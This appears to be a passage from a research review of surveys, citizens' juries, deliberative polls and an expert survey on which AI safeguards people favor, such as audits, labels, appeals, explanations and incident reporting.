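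In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, researchers at the US research organization RAND, surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI oversight and institutions (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Respondents rated how important it is to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and have a responsible entity oversee them. On a scale up to 10, 78% gave a score of 6 or higher. A 6 is only moderate support, but 48% gave a 10.

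The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who named an option, more than half chose either a partnership between countries or one between government and business. The question was about running systems rather than inspecting them, so the answers don't show who should carry out audits. They do suggest that a broadly supported proposal could lose some support once a bill names the agency in charge. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question may have avoided that problem, because each respondent could imagine an overseer they trusted.

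American opinion on international oversight looks similarly unsettled. In a July 2023 poll that presented arguments for both sides, 41% of US voters preferred international regulation and 24% preferred national regulation. RAND's respondents liked partnerships, but Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents were indifferent.

### What would reassure people in the UK

Most of these questions concern broad goals or institutions, but the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, asked about specific measures. Between October 25 and November 24, 2024, they asked 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% chose procedures for appealing AI decisions, and 61% chose information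 about how AI systems had made decisions about them.

Respondents could choose several options, and at least 37% must have chosen both laws and appeals. The options also overlap, because a right to appeal would often come from a law. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’*, which covers the survey's first wave two years earlier, gives the options' wording more fully. The appeal option read "clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision", which combines redress with human review, and the laws option included bans on certain uses. In that wave, 62% chose laws and 59% chose appeals. Demand seems to have grown since, although the researchers warn that the two samples differed.

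A measure that reassures people also doesn't necessarily protect them. An appeal procedure could comfort people who will never use it, while a safety test could prevent harm even if nobody hears about it. These figures are directly useful to a local council that wants residents to accept its software, but not to a developer that wants to know which measure prevents the most harm.

The answers about particular uses help explain why appeals are popular. When asked about software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, 60% of respondents worried that it would be less able than a welfare officer to take account of individual circumstances, and 60% worried that officers would rely on it instead of their own judgment. Only 14% worried that it would discriminate more than officers do, and 39% thought it would discriminate less. Human review directly addresses the worry about individual circumstances,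 while a bias audit addresses a problem that few people expected. This low concern about discrimination doesn't make an audit less useful, since only 18% of respondents had heard of this use of AI.

The survey also asked people to weigh explanations against accuracy. It told them that AI systems aim to make faster and more accurate decisions than humans can, but that nobody may be able to explain how a system reached its decision. 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, with 37% saying that humans, not computers, should decide. Only 8% put accuracy first. But the question didn't specify how much accuracy would be lost. Someone who would accept one extra mistake in a thousand loan decisions to get an explanation might not accept one in ten, particularly for cancer diagnoses.

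On control, 88% said it was important for government or regulators, not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm. This power is close to an off switch for a single product, and the question at least specifies who would use it.

### Party, age and familiarity with AI

American Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the amount of regulation than about its main goals. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties considered human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation very important. Democrats cared more about the environment, and Republicans about economic growth and competition with China. But 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. A safeguard presented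 as human control may therefore attract more agreement than the same safeguard presented as more regulation, though none of these pollsters tested that.

Outside the US, the results on ideology are mixed. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that people on the left wanted stricter workplace rules than people on the right, but that the job scenarios changed opinions across the spectrum, including among radical-right voters. Lundgren and Tallberg found no real difference between left and right in the choice between safety and innovation.

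Age has no simple effect. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over. But in the seven-country survey, people aged 65 and over supported regulation more than those under 35, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for education, income and several attitudes. In the UK, older people preferred an independent regulator to be responsible for safety, while those aged 18 to 44 preferred companies to be responsible. Young adults may worry more about AI but look less to regulators to address their concerns.

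Lundgren and Tallberg separately examined people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. Compared with people who had none of these, this group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. Many AI experts have all three characteristics, so some of the gap between experts and the public may reflect social position instead of expertise. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

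There is less evidence about people who use AI. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of adults had used it at least a few times in the past month and 65% wanted more regulation, so at least 32% both used AI and wanted more regulation. Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to weaken the preference for safety. In the seven-country survey, people who correctly answered three questions about AI preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else. The questions were easy, such as recognizing face recognition as a use of AI, so they can't show what effect a deeper understanding would have.

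### Safeguards that pollsters rarely ask about

Pollsters often ask about regulation, human control and the pace of development, but much less often about the individual safeguards that a developer or regulator must choose between. Audits usually appear only as part of something broader, such as Quinnipiac's "independent safety standards" or RAND's monitoring by a "responsible entity". The AI Policy Institute's questions about testing before release are an exception. Questions about redress are mostly about appeals, and few cover compensation or who should pay it. Pollsters also rarely ask about incident reports, labels on AI content, or either kind of training.

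The gaps in these surveys include incident reports, which experts favor, and labels, which lay people favor. Pollsters have a practical reason to avoid some of these topics. People already have some idea of what "human control" means, but pollsters asking about incident reporting must first explain who reports what to whom, and that explanation can influence the answer.

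## Safeguards that lay people propose themselves

People who answer a survey question from a list rarely give an answer that isn't on it, even when they're allowed to. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a survey after the 2008 US presidential election in which one group of voters picked the issue that had mattered most to them from five options, and another group answered in their own words. Of the voters given the list, 58% picked the economy and only 8% used the option to name something else. Of those who answered in their own words, only 35% named the economy, and 43% named something that wasn't among the five options. A poll without an item on labels for AI content therefore won't show how many people would have asked for labels.

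*Wiki surveys* describes one remedy, which is to let respondents add their own ideas. The New York City Mayor's Office asked residents to choose between pairs of ideas for a greener city and let them suggest others. It started with 25 ideas, and participants added 464. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants, so a vote on the original list alone would have missed them.

Open questions have a weakness too, because they may partly measure how well people put their views into words. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, tested this on US political surveys and found that almost everybody answered, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question. But the first thing a person writes down still may not be what they care about most, so it makes sense to collect ideas first and then ask people to rate them, as Barnett and colleagues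 did.

### From short stories to 228 proposals

Barnett and colleagues studied ten harms that AI could cause in the news media, including misinformation, unemployment and addiction. They began with a ranking of harms based on earlier ratings, in which severity counted twice as much as any other factor. A policy expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. So researchers made the final choice of the harms for which lay people proposed safeguards.

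The language model GPT-4 wrote the short stories that made each harm concrete. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that adds expert estimates of cost, includes two of them. In one, a day laborer reads that drinking pesticide helps with weight loss and considers trying it. In the other, a journalist has lost her job to software that now writes her newspaper.

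Forty people each read three stories about different harms. After each story they gave four answers, each naming who could prevent the harm and what they should do, such as "schools should teach digital literacy". This produced about 480 stakeholder-action pairs. The researchers merged similar pairs and grouped the stakeholders, so that "Congress" became "government". They also dropped ideas that no policy could carry out, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI content. That left 228 pairs, with 12 kinds of stakeholder and 41 kinds of action.

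Another 86 people then read the stories and rated random selections of the proposals. They rated their agreement with each proposal from 1 to 7 and its priority as low, medium or high, which the researchers scored as 1, 2 or 3. Each proposal received about 16 ratings on average. With so few, a different set of raters could easily have changed a proposal's average priority by 0.3 or 0.4 points, enough to move it several places in the ranking.

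### Who should act

Government was the actor in 27% of the proposals, technology companies in 26%, news publishers in 21%, schools in 9% and social media companies in 6%. These are shares of the merged proposals, not of the participants, so if ten people wanted the same law against the same harm, it counted once. A high share therefore means people proposed many different things for that actor to do. The gap between government and technology companies is only two or three proposals, and slightly different merging could have reversed it.

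*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which counted people instead. In August 2025, it asked 960 US participants to write who should address the harms of generative AI. Regulators or government bodies came up in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, and users in 11.6%. Many people (29.5%) wanted several parties to share the job, and few mentioned auditors. Government and companies were again almost level, although this survey covered many uses of AI outside the news. The large share for news publishers in the earlier study probably reflects that study's focus on news.

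Proposals for government action did much worse once people rated them. Across the ten harms, government was the actor in only 10% of the top-five proposals, compared with 36% for news publishers, 22% for technology companies and 18% for schools. Part of the reason is that people had often asked government to ban or punish something. But people also seem to have liked the same action less when government was the one taking it. The table shows mean agreement for similar proposals about the same harm.

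| Action | Harm | News publishers act | Government acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI content | Sensationalism | 6.67 | 6.12 |
| Require fact checking | Lack of fact checking | 6.41 | 5.35 |
| Limit AI in news | Misinformation | 5.69 | 4.29 |
| Ban AI from news writing | Sensationalism | 5.60 | 4.35 |
| Ban AI from news writing | Lack of fact checking | 4.47 | 4.11 |

Government scored lower in all five rows, though the wording differs a little within each row and chance could explain any single gap. Barnett and colleagues suggest that Americans are used to self-regulation, but that fits poorly with the polls in which most Americans want more regulation of AI. A simpler explanation may be that these proposals would have the government interfere with the press. People were much more willing to have it punish wrongdoers. A proposal to punish or fine companies that use AI for harmful acts had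 a mean agreement of 6.56 and ranked second among the safeguards against loss of control.

Support for audits also depended on who would carry them out. A proposal for independent third parties to audit technology companies' models averaged 6.18 for agreement, and one for companies to hire such parties to check for bias averaged 6.40. A proposal for the government to audit models before the public could use them averaged only 3.67, the sixth-lowest score of all 228 proposals. That proposal addressed biased news, so its low score may not carry over to tests of the most powerful systems, which most voters polled by the AI Policy Institute supported even with government experts in charge.

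### What people rated highest and lowest

Fact checking ranked first for seven of the ten harms, including unemployment, for which participants proposed that news publishers employ people to check AI's work. It accounted for 28% of the top-five places. Transparency and education tied for second. Transparency mostly meant labels on AI content or more insight into why a model gives a particular answer. Participants clearly preferred schools over other actors that could educate people.

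Fact checking is easy to like, and nobody told the raters what it would cost or what publishers might cut to pay for it. Barnett and colleagues considered some versions implausible because of limited money or technology, including hiring more fact checkers and automating the checks.

Raters generally agreed with the proposals, with a mean agreement of 5.65 out of 7 and two-thirds of ratings at 6 or 7. Priority ratings were 48% high, 33% medium and 19% low. Raters could mark every proposal as high priority, but the priority question still added information. Independent audits of technology companies, for example, averaged 6.18 for agreement but ranked 26th by priority among 31 safeguards against political manipulation.

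Two of the proposals resemble the incident reports that pollsters rarely ask about, but they would inform the public rather than a regulator. One would have publishers alert the public when AI had led to sensationalized stories, and the other would have them warn about attempts at manipulation. Agreement averaged 6.33 for the first and 6.50 for the second.

Bans, limits and anything assigned to local communities dominated the bottom of the lists, though support for limits depended on what they restricted. People strongly agreed (6.90) that publishers should moderate their use of AI to prevent misinformation, and agreed (6.09) that technology companies should limit the use of their models in news and politics. They agreed much less with restrictions that might affect them personally. Limits on access to AI models averaged 3.41 as a safeguard against misinformation, and age limits averaged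 3.31 as a safeguard against addiction.

A proposal's priority also depended on the story it followed. The proposal that publishers should "ban the use of AI in news articles" had an average priority of 2.50 after stories about biased news, ninth of 22 proposals, but 1.68 after stories about unchecked news, 17th of 18. A ban may have seemed more worthwhile for biased, personalized news because that problem has no simple fix, while missing fact checks have an obvious remedy that is milder than a ban.

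### Why a rare idea can rank high

Only one participant proposed that technology companies should get users' consent before training personalization algorithms, the software that picks what each person sees. Yet when others read the proposal, their agreement averaged 6.24, and it ranked fourth by priority among 18 safeguards against loss of control. People only have to read this safeguard to rate it, but to propose it they have to know that companies train such software on users' data and then think of consent as the answer.

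Bans, by contrast, made up 7% of the proposals, as many as transparency requirements, but mostly received poor ratings. Participants had to give four answers per story, which may have increased the number of bans, because someone with one firm idea had to come up with three more and "ban it" comes to mind easily. People may also propose a ban to show how seriously they take a harm, but prefer something milder when they see the alternatives.

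How often people suggest a safeguard is a poor guide to how much people want it. A developer who builds whatever comes up most often in user feedback could miss a safeguard that nearly all users would welcome. Asking a second group to rate the suggestions, including the rare ones, is an easy way to find such safeguards.

### When an average hides a split

Agreement with "employers should not replace human jobs with AI" varied widely, although the mean of 5.08 on a scale from 1 to 7 looks like mild support. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 2.23, which is large for that scale. For example, 12 people would produce the same mean and standard deviation if they gave five 7s, two 6s, one 5, two 3s, one 2 and one 1. In that group, seven people strongly favor the proposal, four are against it, and only one is near the average.

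A proposal for nonprofit organizations to raise awareness of AI's harms had almost the same mean (5.17) as the rule against replacing workers, but a smaller standard deviation (1.40), so most people must have mildly agreed with it. A policymaker could fund the awareness campaign with little opposition, while a rule against replacing workers would please many people a great deal and anger a sizable minority.

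A priority rating is also harder to interpret when people disagree about the proposal. The proposal that publishers should limit AI in journalism ranked fifth of 22 for priority as a safeguard against bias, with a score of 2.62, but its agreement ratings had a standard deviation of 2.22. Barnett and colleagues take such results to mean that people consider the discussion important but differ on the answer. That may be right, but supporters may instead have rated the proposal a high priority and opponents a low one. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

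### How far the results apply

Both groups of participants were US residents on Prolific, and the researchers did not try to match them to the population. They also assumed, without checking, that participants had no professional link to the technology. People on Prolific may know AI unusually well. Li and colleagues also recruited there, and 85% of their participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey. Li and colleagues' recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted some of those users.

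Using GPT-4 to write the stories was sensible because Barnett and colleagues wanted each story to show a single harm, and people tend to mix several together. But in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), the paper the stories come from, GPT-4 could adequately depict only 39 of 50 media harms, so the raters never saw stories about the other 11.

Stories help people think more broadly. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compares people who named harms without a story, after reading one, or after a story with interactive discussion. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm and measured their variety with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more types. Entropy was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with one and 3.7 with discussion, equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types. The experiment was about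 harms, so stories may not widen people's ideas about safeguards as much.

What people think of also depends on the subject of the story they read. Li and colleagues showed participants situations in which a chatbot failed at common-sense reasoning. Participants worried about false beliefs when the chatbot was helping with a trivia night, and about injury when it was suggesting recipes for a guest with a nut allergy. People who read stories about the news would likewise naturally think of fact checkers. None of the 228 proposals includes an appeal against an AI decision or an off switch, but the stories were about news, not refused loans or systems that people could no longer control. Fact checking's first place is therefore good evidence of what people would propose for news media, but very little evidence of what they would propose for hospitals, hiring or weapons.

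### Do these ratings conflict with polls on slowing AI?

Three of the proposals would halt AI development, and their mean agreement ranged from 3.18 to 4.23, around or below the middle of the scale. These ratings seem at odds with the September 2026 polls in which most Americans called AI development too fast or wanted it slowed or stopped, but none of the 228 proposals was to slow it down. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30% chose a stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. If 30% of raters had given such a halt a 7 and the rest had averaged a 2, the mean would have been 3.5. The proposal to halt development until further research had a mean of 3.53 and a standard deviation of 2.56, which fits such a split.

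The purpose of the halt differed too. The raters were considering whether to stop AI development to prevent unreliable or addictive news, and they were also shown milder remedies. A person could easily reject a halt for that purpose and still want a pause on systems that might escape human control. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute similarly preferred guardrails to a temporary ban, but they preferred the ban to no regulation at all. Opinion may also have changed, since the polls came more than a year after the ratings. To test these explanations, researchers would have to present the same people with "slow down" and "stop", along with audits and fact checking, for a harm serious enough to make stopping a reasonable option.

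## What changes when people learn and deliberate

Most people in these surveys answered within minutes, and few were told about a safeguard's trade-offs. Deliberative methods give people time to learn about a question, hear from experts who disagree, and debate it among themselves before they answer. The drawbacks are that far fewer people take part and someone has to decide what they learn.

### Juries, polls and assemblies

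Organizers of a citizens' jury recruit one or two dozen people who roughly match the population and give them one question to answer. Over several days, the jurors hear and question expert witnesses, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote. A survey can also make people choose between two things they value, but jurors can first learn what each choice involves, and they leave a record of their reasons.

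A deliberative poll involves more people, often hundreds, and takes between a few hours and a weekend. Participants fill in a survey, receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and discuss the proposals in small groups. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts. At the end, everyone fills in the same survey again so the organizers can measure how far opinions moved. If the organizers also survey a control group, they can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the month's news.

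An online assembly ends with a written policy. In the version that Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, participants join large online dialogues, and software looks for points on which people from different camps agree. GPT-4 turns those points into draft clauses, experts and members of the public revise the draft, and a vote follows. People who write a policy have to settle details that a poll can leave open. For example, a pollster can find 70% support for labels on AI content without anyone deciding what a label must say.

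### An early exercise with little deliberation

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, ran what it called an "alignment assembly" with OpenAI, which had agreed to respond to the results. Despite the name, participants mostly voted on pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public. According to the organization's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the participants were 1,000 Americans recruited to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could also add statements, and the final pool had 92 from the organizers and 44 from participants.

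The five statements that ranked highest all came from participants. The top one was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because overreliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The second was about sufficient regulation. When the organizers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Misuse, such as scams and disinformation, ranked highest among the specific risks. Worry about overbearing regulation came last.

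The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. The votes fit that conclusion, but governance had an advantage because a statement about sufficient regulation covers every risk. Someone who fears scams and someone who fears unemployment can both pick it over a statement about the other's worry. Wording also affected the rankings. A statement about AI spreading misinformation ranked 8th of 136, while one about its use for disinformation ranked 35th. The last-place statement was in favor of getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild", which many opponents of regulation would also reject.

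The votes give some evidence about monitoring, which pollsters rarely ask about. Two statements about looking for harms after a system's release as well as before it ranked 22nd and 33rd, both in the top quarter. A complete halt to AI got no rank because the moderators removed statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all.

The voters didn't hear from experts or discuss their choices with each other before voting. Six of them later joined a roundtable with OpenAI, where one man learned that chatbots don't generally update themselves from users' conversations, so he couldn't teach his chatbot new traits. He wished he could have found this out earlier. In a jury or deliberative poll, he could have asked an expert before voting.

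### British juries put a price on explanations

Two British juries show what people will give up for an explanation, which is a transparency safeguard. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on 18 people who met for five days in Manchester in February 2019 and another 18 who did the same in Coventry. The organizers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble England's population, including in their comfort with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

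The Jefferson Center, the US organization that developed citizens' juries in the 1970s and supplied the facilitators, describes the first two days. Jurors heard from four experts in all. The sessions began with an introduction to AI and the relevant law, and later two experts argued opposite sides on whether performance or explanation should come first. The jurors then considered four decisions that software might make. For each one they chose between three systems, and the more accurate systems offered less explanation. These are the combined votes of the 36 jurors:

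| Decision | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Judging an offender's risk of reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors thought mainly about lives saved and kidneys wasted. Some in Coventry compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you have won. An explanation seemed more useful to jurors in hiring and criminal justice, because a rejected applicant could do better next time and an offender could learn what to change. Jurors also doubted that a job has one best candidate, so accuracy mattered less to them in hiring. They worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice than in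 medicine.

The kidney votes show how much difference a stated trade-off makes. Thirteen jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that offered one. In the later UK survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, most people wanted an explanation with every decision, but they didn't know how much accuracy they would give up for it. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI when they didn't have to give up any accuracy for it.

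The criminal justice vote is only limited evidence that jurors preferred full explanation. The system that fully explained its decisions came first with 15 votes, but 21 jurors chose a more accurate system that explained less. If the eight who voted for the most accurate system preferred the middle option to the fully explained one, the middle option would have won a direct vote between those two by 21 to 15.

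Jurors also had no way to vote against automation, because every option was an automated system. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 had said they weren't comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. The 31 votes for the most accurate stroke system show that jurors preferred it to the other two systems, but not whether they preferred it to a doctor.

### Rules for chatbots before and after discussion

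The British jurors voted on the systems only once, so the results can't show whether the five days changed their minds. A set of deliberative polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta in October 2023 can show whether people changed their minds, at least about rules on how chatbots treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US spent a weekend on 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. Software moderated the small groups by managing the speaking queue and nudging people who had stayed quiet.

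The table shows the percentage of participants in two of the countries who favored each use of personal data.

| A chatbot should use... | US before | US after | Germany before | Germany after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past chats, even if the user isn't told | 43.7 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 24.7 |
| Past chats, if the user is told | 67.2 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| Past chats, if the user is told and can see and delete them | 67.3 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
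| Online activity, with the user's permission | 67.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 |

Before the discussions, people in both countries barely distinguished between being told about the use of their chats and also being able to delete them, with the two proposals within about a point of each other. Afterwards, the proposal that included deletion led by 3.5 points in the US and 7 in Germany. Discussion seems to have helped people see that deletion lets them do something about a company's use of their data, beyond just knowing about it.

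Some of this movement came from people forming an opinion rather than changing sides. In the US, support for the version with deletion rose by 10.7 points while the share answering "don't know" fell by 8.1 points, so many of the new supporters may have had no opinion before. But some Americans must have turned against secret use of past chats, because opposition to it rose by 16.1 points, from 35.7% to 51.8%, while "don't know" fell by only 6.5 points.

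After the discussions, participants still wanted chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine, but fewer wanted a reminder with every reply. Support for that option fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, and most of the lost support moved to occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. The share of Americans who wanted some form of notice was 91% before the discussions and 95% after.

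Discussion didn't resolve every disagreement between the countries. Participants had the same agenda and a chance to question experts, but at the end of the weekend, 65% of Brazilians and 32% of Germans favored a proposal that let chatbots use people's online activity and didn't mention permission. The gap had been almost the same at the start.

### What a control group adds

Opinions can change over a few weeks without any deliberation, so Stanford also surveyed 1,108 people who didn't take part. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller Norwegian poll, held in June and September 2022, that also had a comparison group. The researchers recruited 207 people and asked them about three government uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting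 about returning to work, and deciding on parole. One group then discussed AI in a five-hour online event, while the other discussed carbon capture (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*).

On a scale from 1 to 7, average support in the AI group rose from 4.3 to 5.2 for both refugees and sick leave, and from 3.6 to 4.5 for parole. In the carbon capture group, each average changed by less than 0.1. Both groups had spent a day deliberating, so the change must have come from what people read and heard about AI rather than from the pleasure of being consulted.

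People became more willing to accept AI in general, but they remained just as reluctant to use it for parole relative to the other two uses. Support for using it in parole was about 0.7 points lower at both the start and the end. A government that looked only at the rise in support could miss this remaining reluctance.

Support could rise because participants learned something true or because they heard a flattering account of AI, and the control group can't separate the two. In the Meta polls, at least, participants also heard about AI's flaws. The share of Spanish participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75%, and the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 53% to 64%.

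The Norwegians rated uses of AI rather than safeguards, but the two can be hard to separate because people may accept a risky use only with a particular safeguard. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 deliberation in which 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but they were open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval, a form of human review, before it finalized an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also consistently prioritized being told when they were dealing with an agent, much like the participants two years earlier.

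If the 2023 results on reminders apply here, people may want to approve a bank transfer but tire of approving every restaurant booking. A company that took "users want final approval" literally could build prompts that users soon click through without reading.

### Who picks the witnesses, the participants and the questions

The organizers of a jury decide what its jurors learn. In the British juries, a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity spoke about the medical decisions, so jurors heard from people close to those the software would affect. The witnesses on hiring and criminal justice were recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the software rather than be judged by it. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have influenced how jurors weighed accuracy against explanation.

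To guard against bias, the organizers had three independent overseers check the scenarios, witness briefs and presentations, and gave some witnesses the explicit job of arguing for one side. Holding two juries offered limited protection because both heard the same presentations. If the choice of witnesses tilted one jury, it would have tilted the other in the same direction. A second jury with different witnesses would be a better test.

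The two juries' votes show how much small groups can vary. On shortlisting job applicants, Manchester's jurors gave each system six votes, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. If jurors had voted independently, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But they had spent days talking to one another, so a few persuasive people could have swayed many votes. Thirty-six jurors therefore provide less evidence than 36 separate survey answers. The medical votes were similar in both cities and lopsided enough to be convincing despite this problem, but a lead of 15 to 13 is too small to be.

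Jurors voted anonymously, which reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove the influence of what they heard from one another. Deliberation is meant to produce some of that influence. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed during discussions strongly predicted how their group's opinion later shifted, and that the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well. The link was no stronger when arguments were new. This suggests that people respond to reasons, not only to how many others hold a view. But people who justify their views well may also be more confident or better liked, which could explain the correlation instead.

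People who agree to deliberate are also unusual. To recruit for the 2023 chatbot polls, the polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people, about 9% of whom took part. The Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited fewer than 1% of them. These participants resembled the rest in gender, income and place of birth, but 61% had a higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. Arnesen and colleagues reweighted the results by age, gender and county and found almost no change, but that doesn't correct for education. Higher pay might bring in more people. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from the same Norwegian research project, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to attend if they were paid more or didn't have to reveal their opinions publicly.

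Even a representative panel stops being typical of the public once its members have learned more than everyone else. The method is meant to have this effect, but it creates a problem for anyone who acts on the results. If a jury persuades a hospital to buy software that can't explain its diagnoses, the hospital's patients won't have heard the five days of evidence that the jurors heard. The hospital would still need to justify the decision to them, and it could start with the jurors' recorded reasons.

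Sponsors have the most influence when they choose the question, before anyone meets. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped fund the British juries because it was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. The jurors considered whether AI should explain itself "even if that results in less accurate decisions". Sometimes a simple model that people can follow is about as accurate as a complex one, so the votes are useful only where explaining decisions would reduce accuracy.

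Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 polls, and the agenda stayed close to product design, such as what data chatbots should use, how human they should seem and whether they should discuss offensive topics. None of the 12 main questions was about outside audits, compensation for harm or who should regulate the company. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, and outside groups did the same for the 2025 forum, which involved six companies. Such checks can make the discussion of a question fairer, but they don't add questions that the sponsor left out. Participants did turn against the secret use of their chats, which counts in the organizers' favor because a company is unlikely to seek that result.

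Organizers can also take their questions from legislation rather than from a company. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The topics included consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI for decisions about work, health care and housing. This agenda is much closer to the choices a legislator faces, but it too has a gap, because the act covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people and leaves out chatbots and other generative AI.

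## What experts rate as effective

Researchers who survey experts choose the participants and the questions, and they usually write the possible answers too. They typically collect safeguards from published documents and invite specialists whose work they know to rate each one. A Delphi study adds further rounds of rating. All of these steps can influence which safeguards receive the highest ratings.

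### How a list of 27 measures came about

Uuk and colleagues ran their survey in August 2024 and published it that November. They began with academic papers, company reports and policy documents, and used their own judgment to pick measures that might reduce systemic risks. Their criteria included whether experts had already recommended a measure for similar risks and whether some companies already used it, so the list favors ideas that specialists already discuss. In June 2024, 15 people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI rated a draft of 37 measures, and the researchers then cut the list to 27.

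The final list was shorter partly because it combined some measures that were separate on the draft list. One combined measure, reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, received the highest ratings in the survey, but we can't tell from the results which of its two parts the experts valued more. Another item, "risk-focused governance structures", covered board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal auditors and rules that require several people to approve a decision.

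Besides the 76 experts who finished the survey, 29 started but didn't finish. The task was demanding because participants had to give 108 ratings, scoring each measure against four risks from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. This meant that a specialist in discrimination, for example, also rated safeguards against biological weapons.

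Academics made up 41% of the panel and nonprofit staff 39%. People from industry made up 17% of those invited, but only six took part. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that such a panel may lean toward caution and know too little about practical obstacles. Three of the six authors, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that advocates AI regulation.

### Which measures the panel favored

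Participants rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. They then picked the ten measures they thought would together reduce systemic risks most. For each measure, the table shows the percentage who agreed and the percentage who picked it. Uuk and colleagues recommend the first eight measures listed.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | Chosen in top ten |
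|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
| Whistleblower protections | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 54 |
| Risk assessments before release | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 53 |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74 | 59 | 79 | 63 | 49 |
| Risk limits that trigger a halt | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 | 45 |
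| Outside checks of a company's own testing | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 | 45 |
| Filters for dangerous inputs and outputs | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 | 42 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Deep model access for vetted researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 | 18 |
| Harmlessness training | 37 | 37 | 46 | 51 | 17 |
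| Unlearning | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 | 9 |

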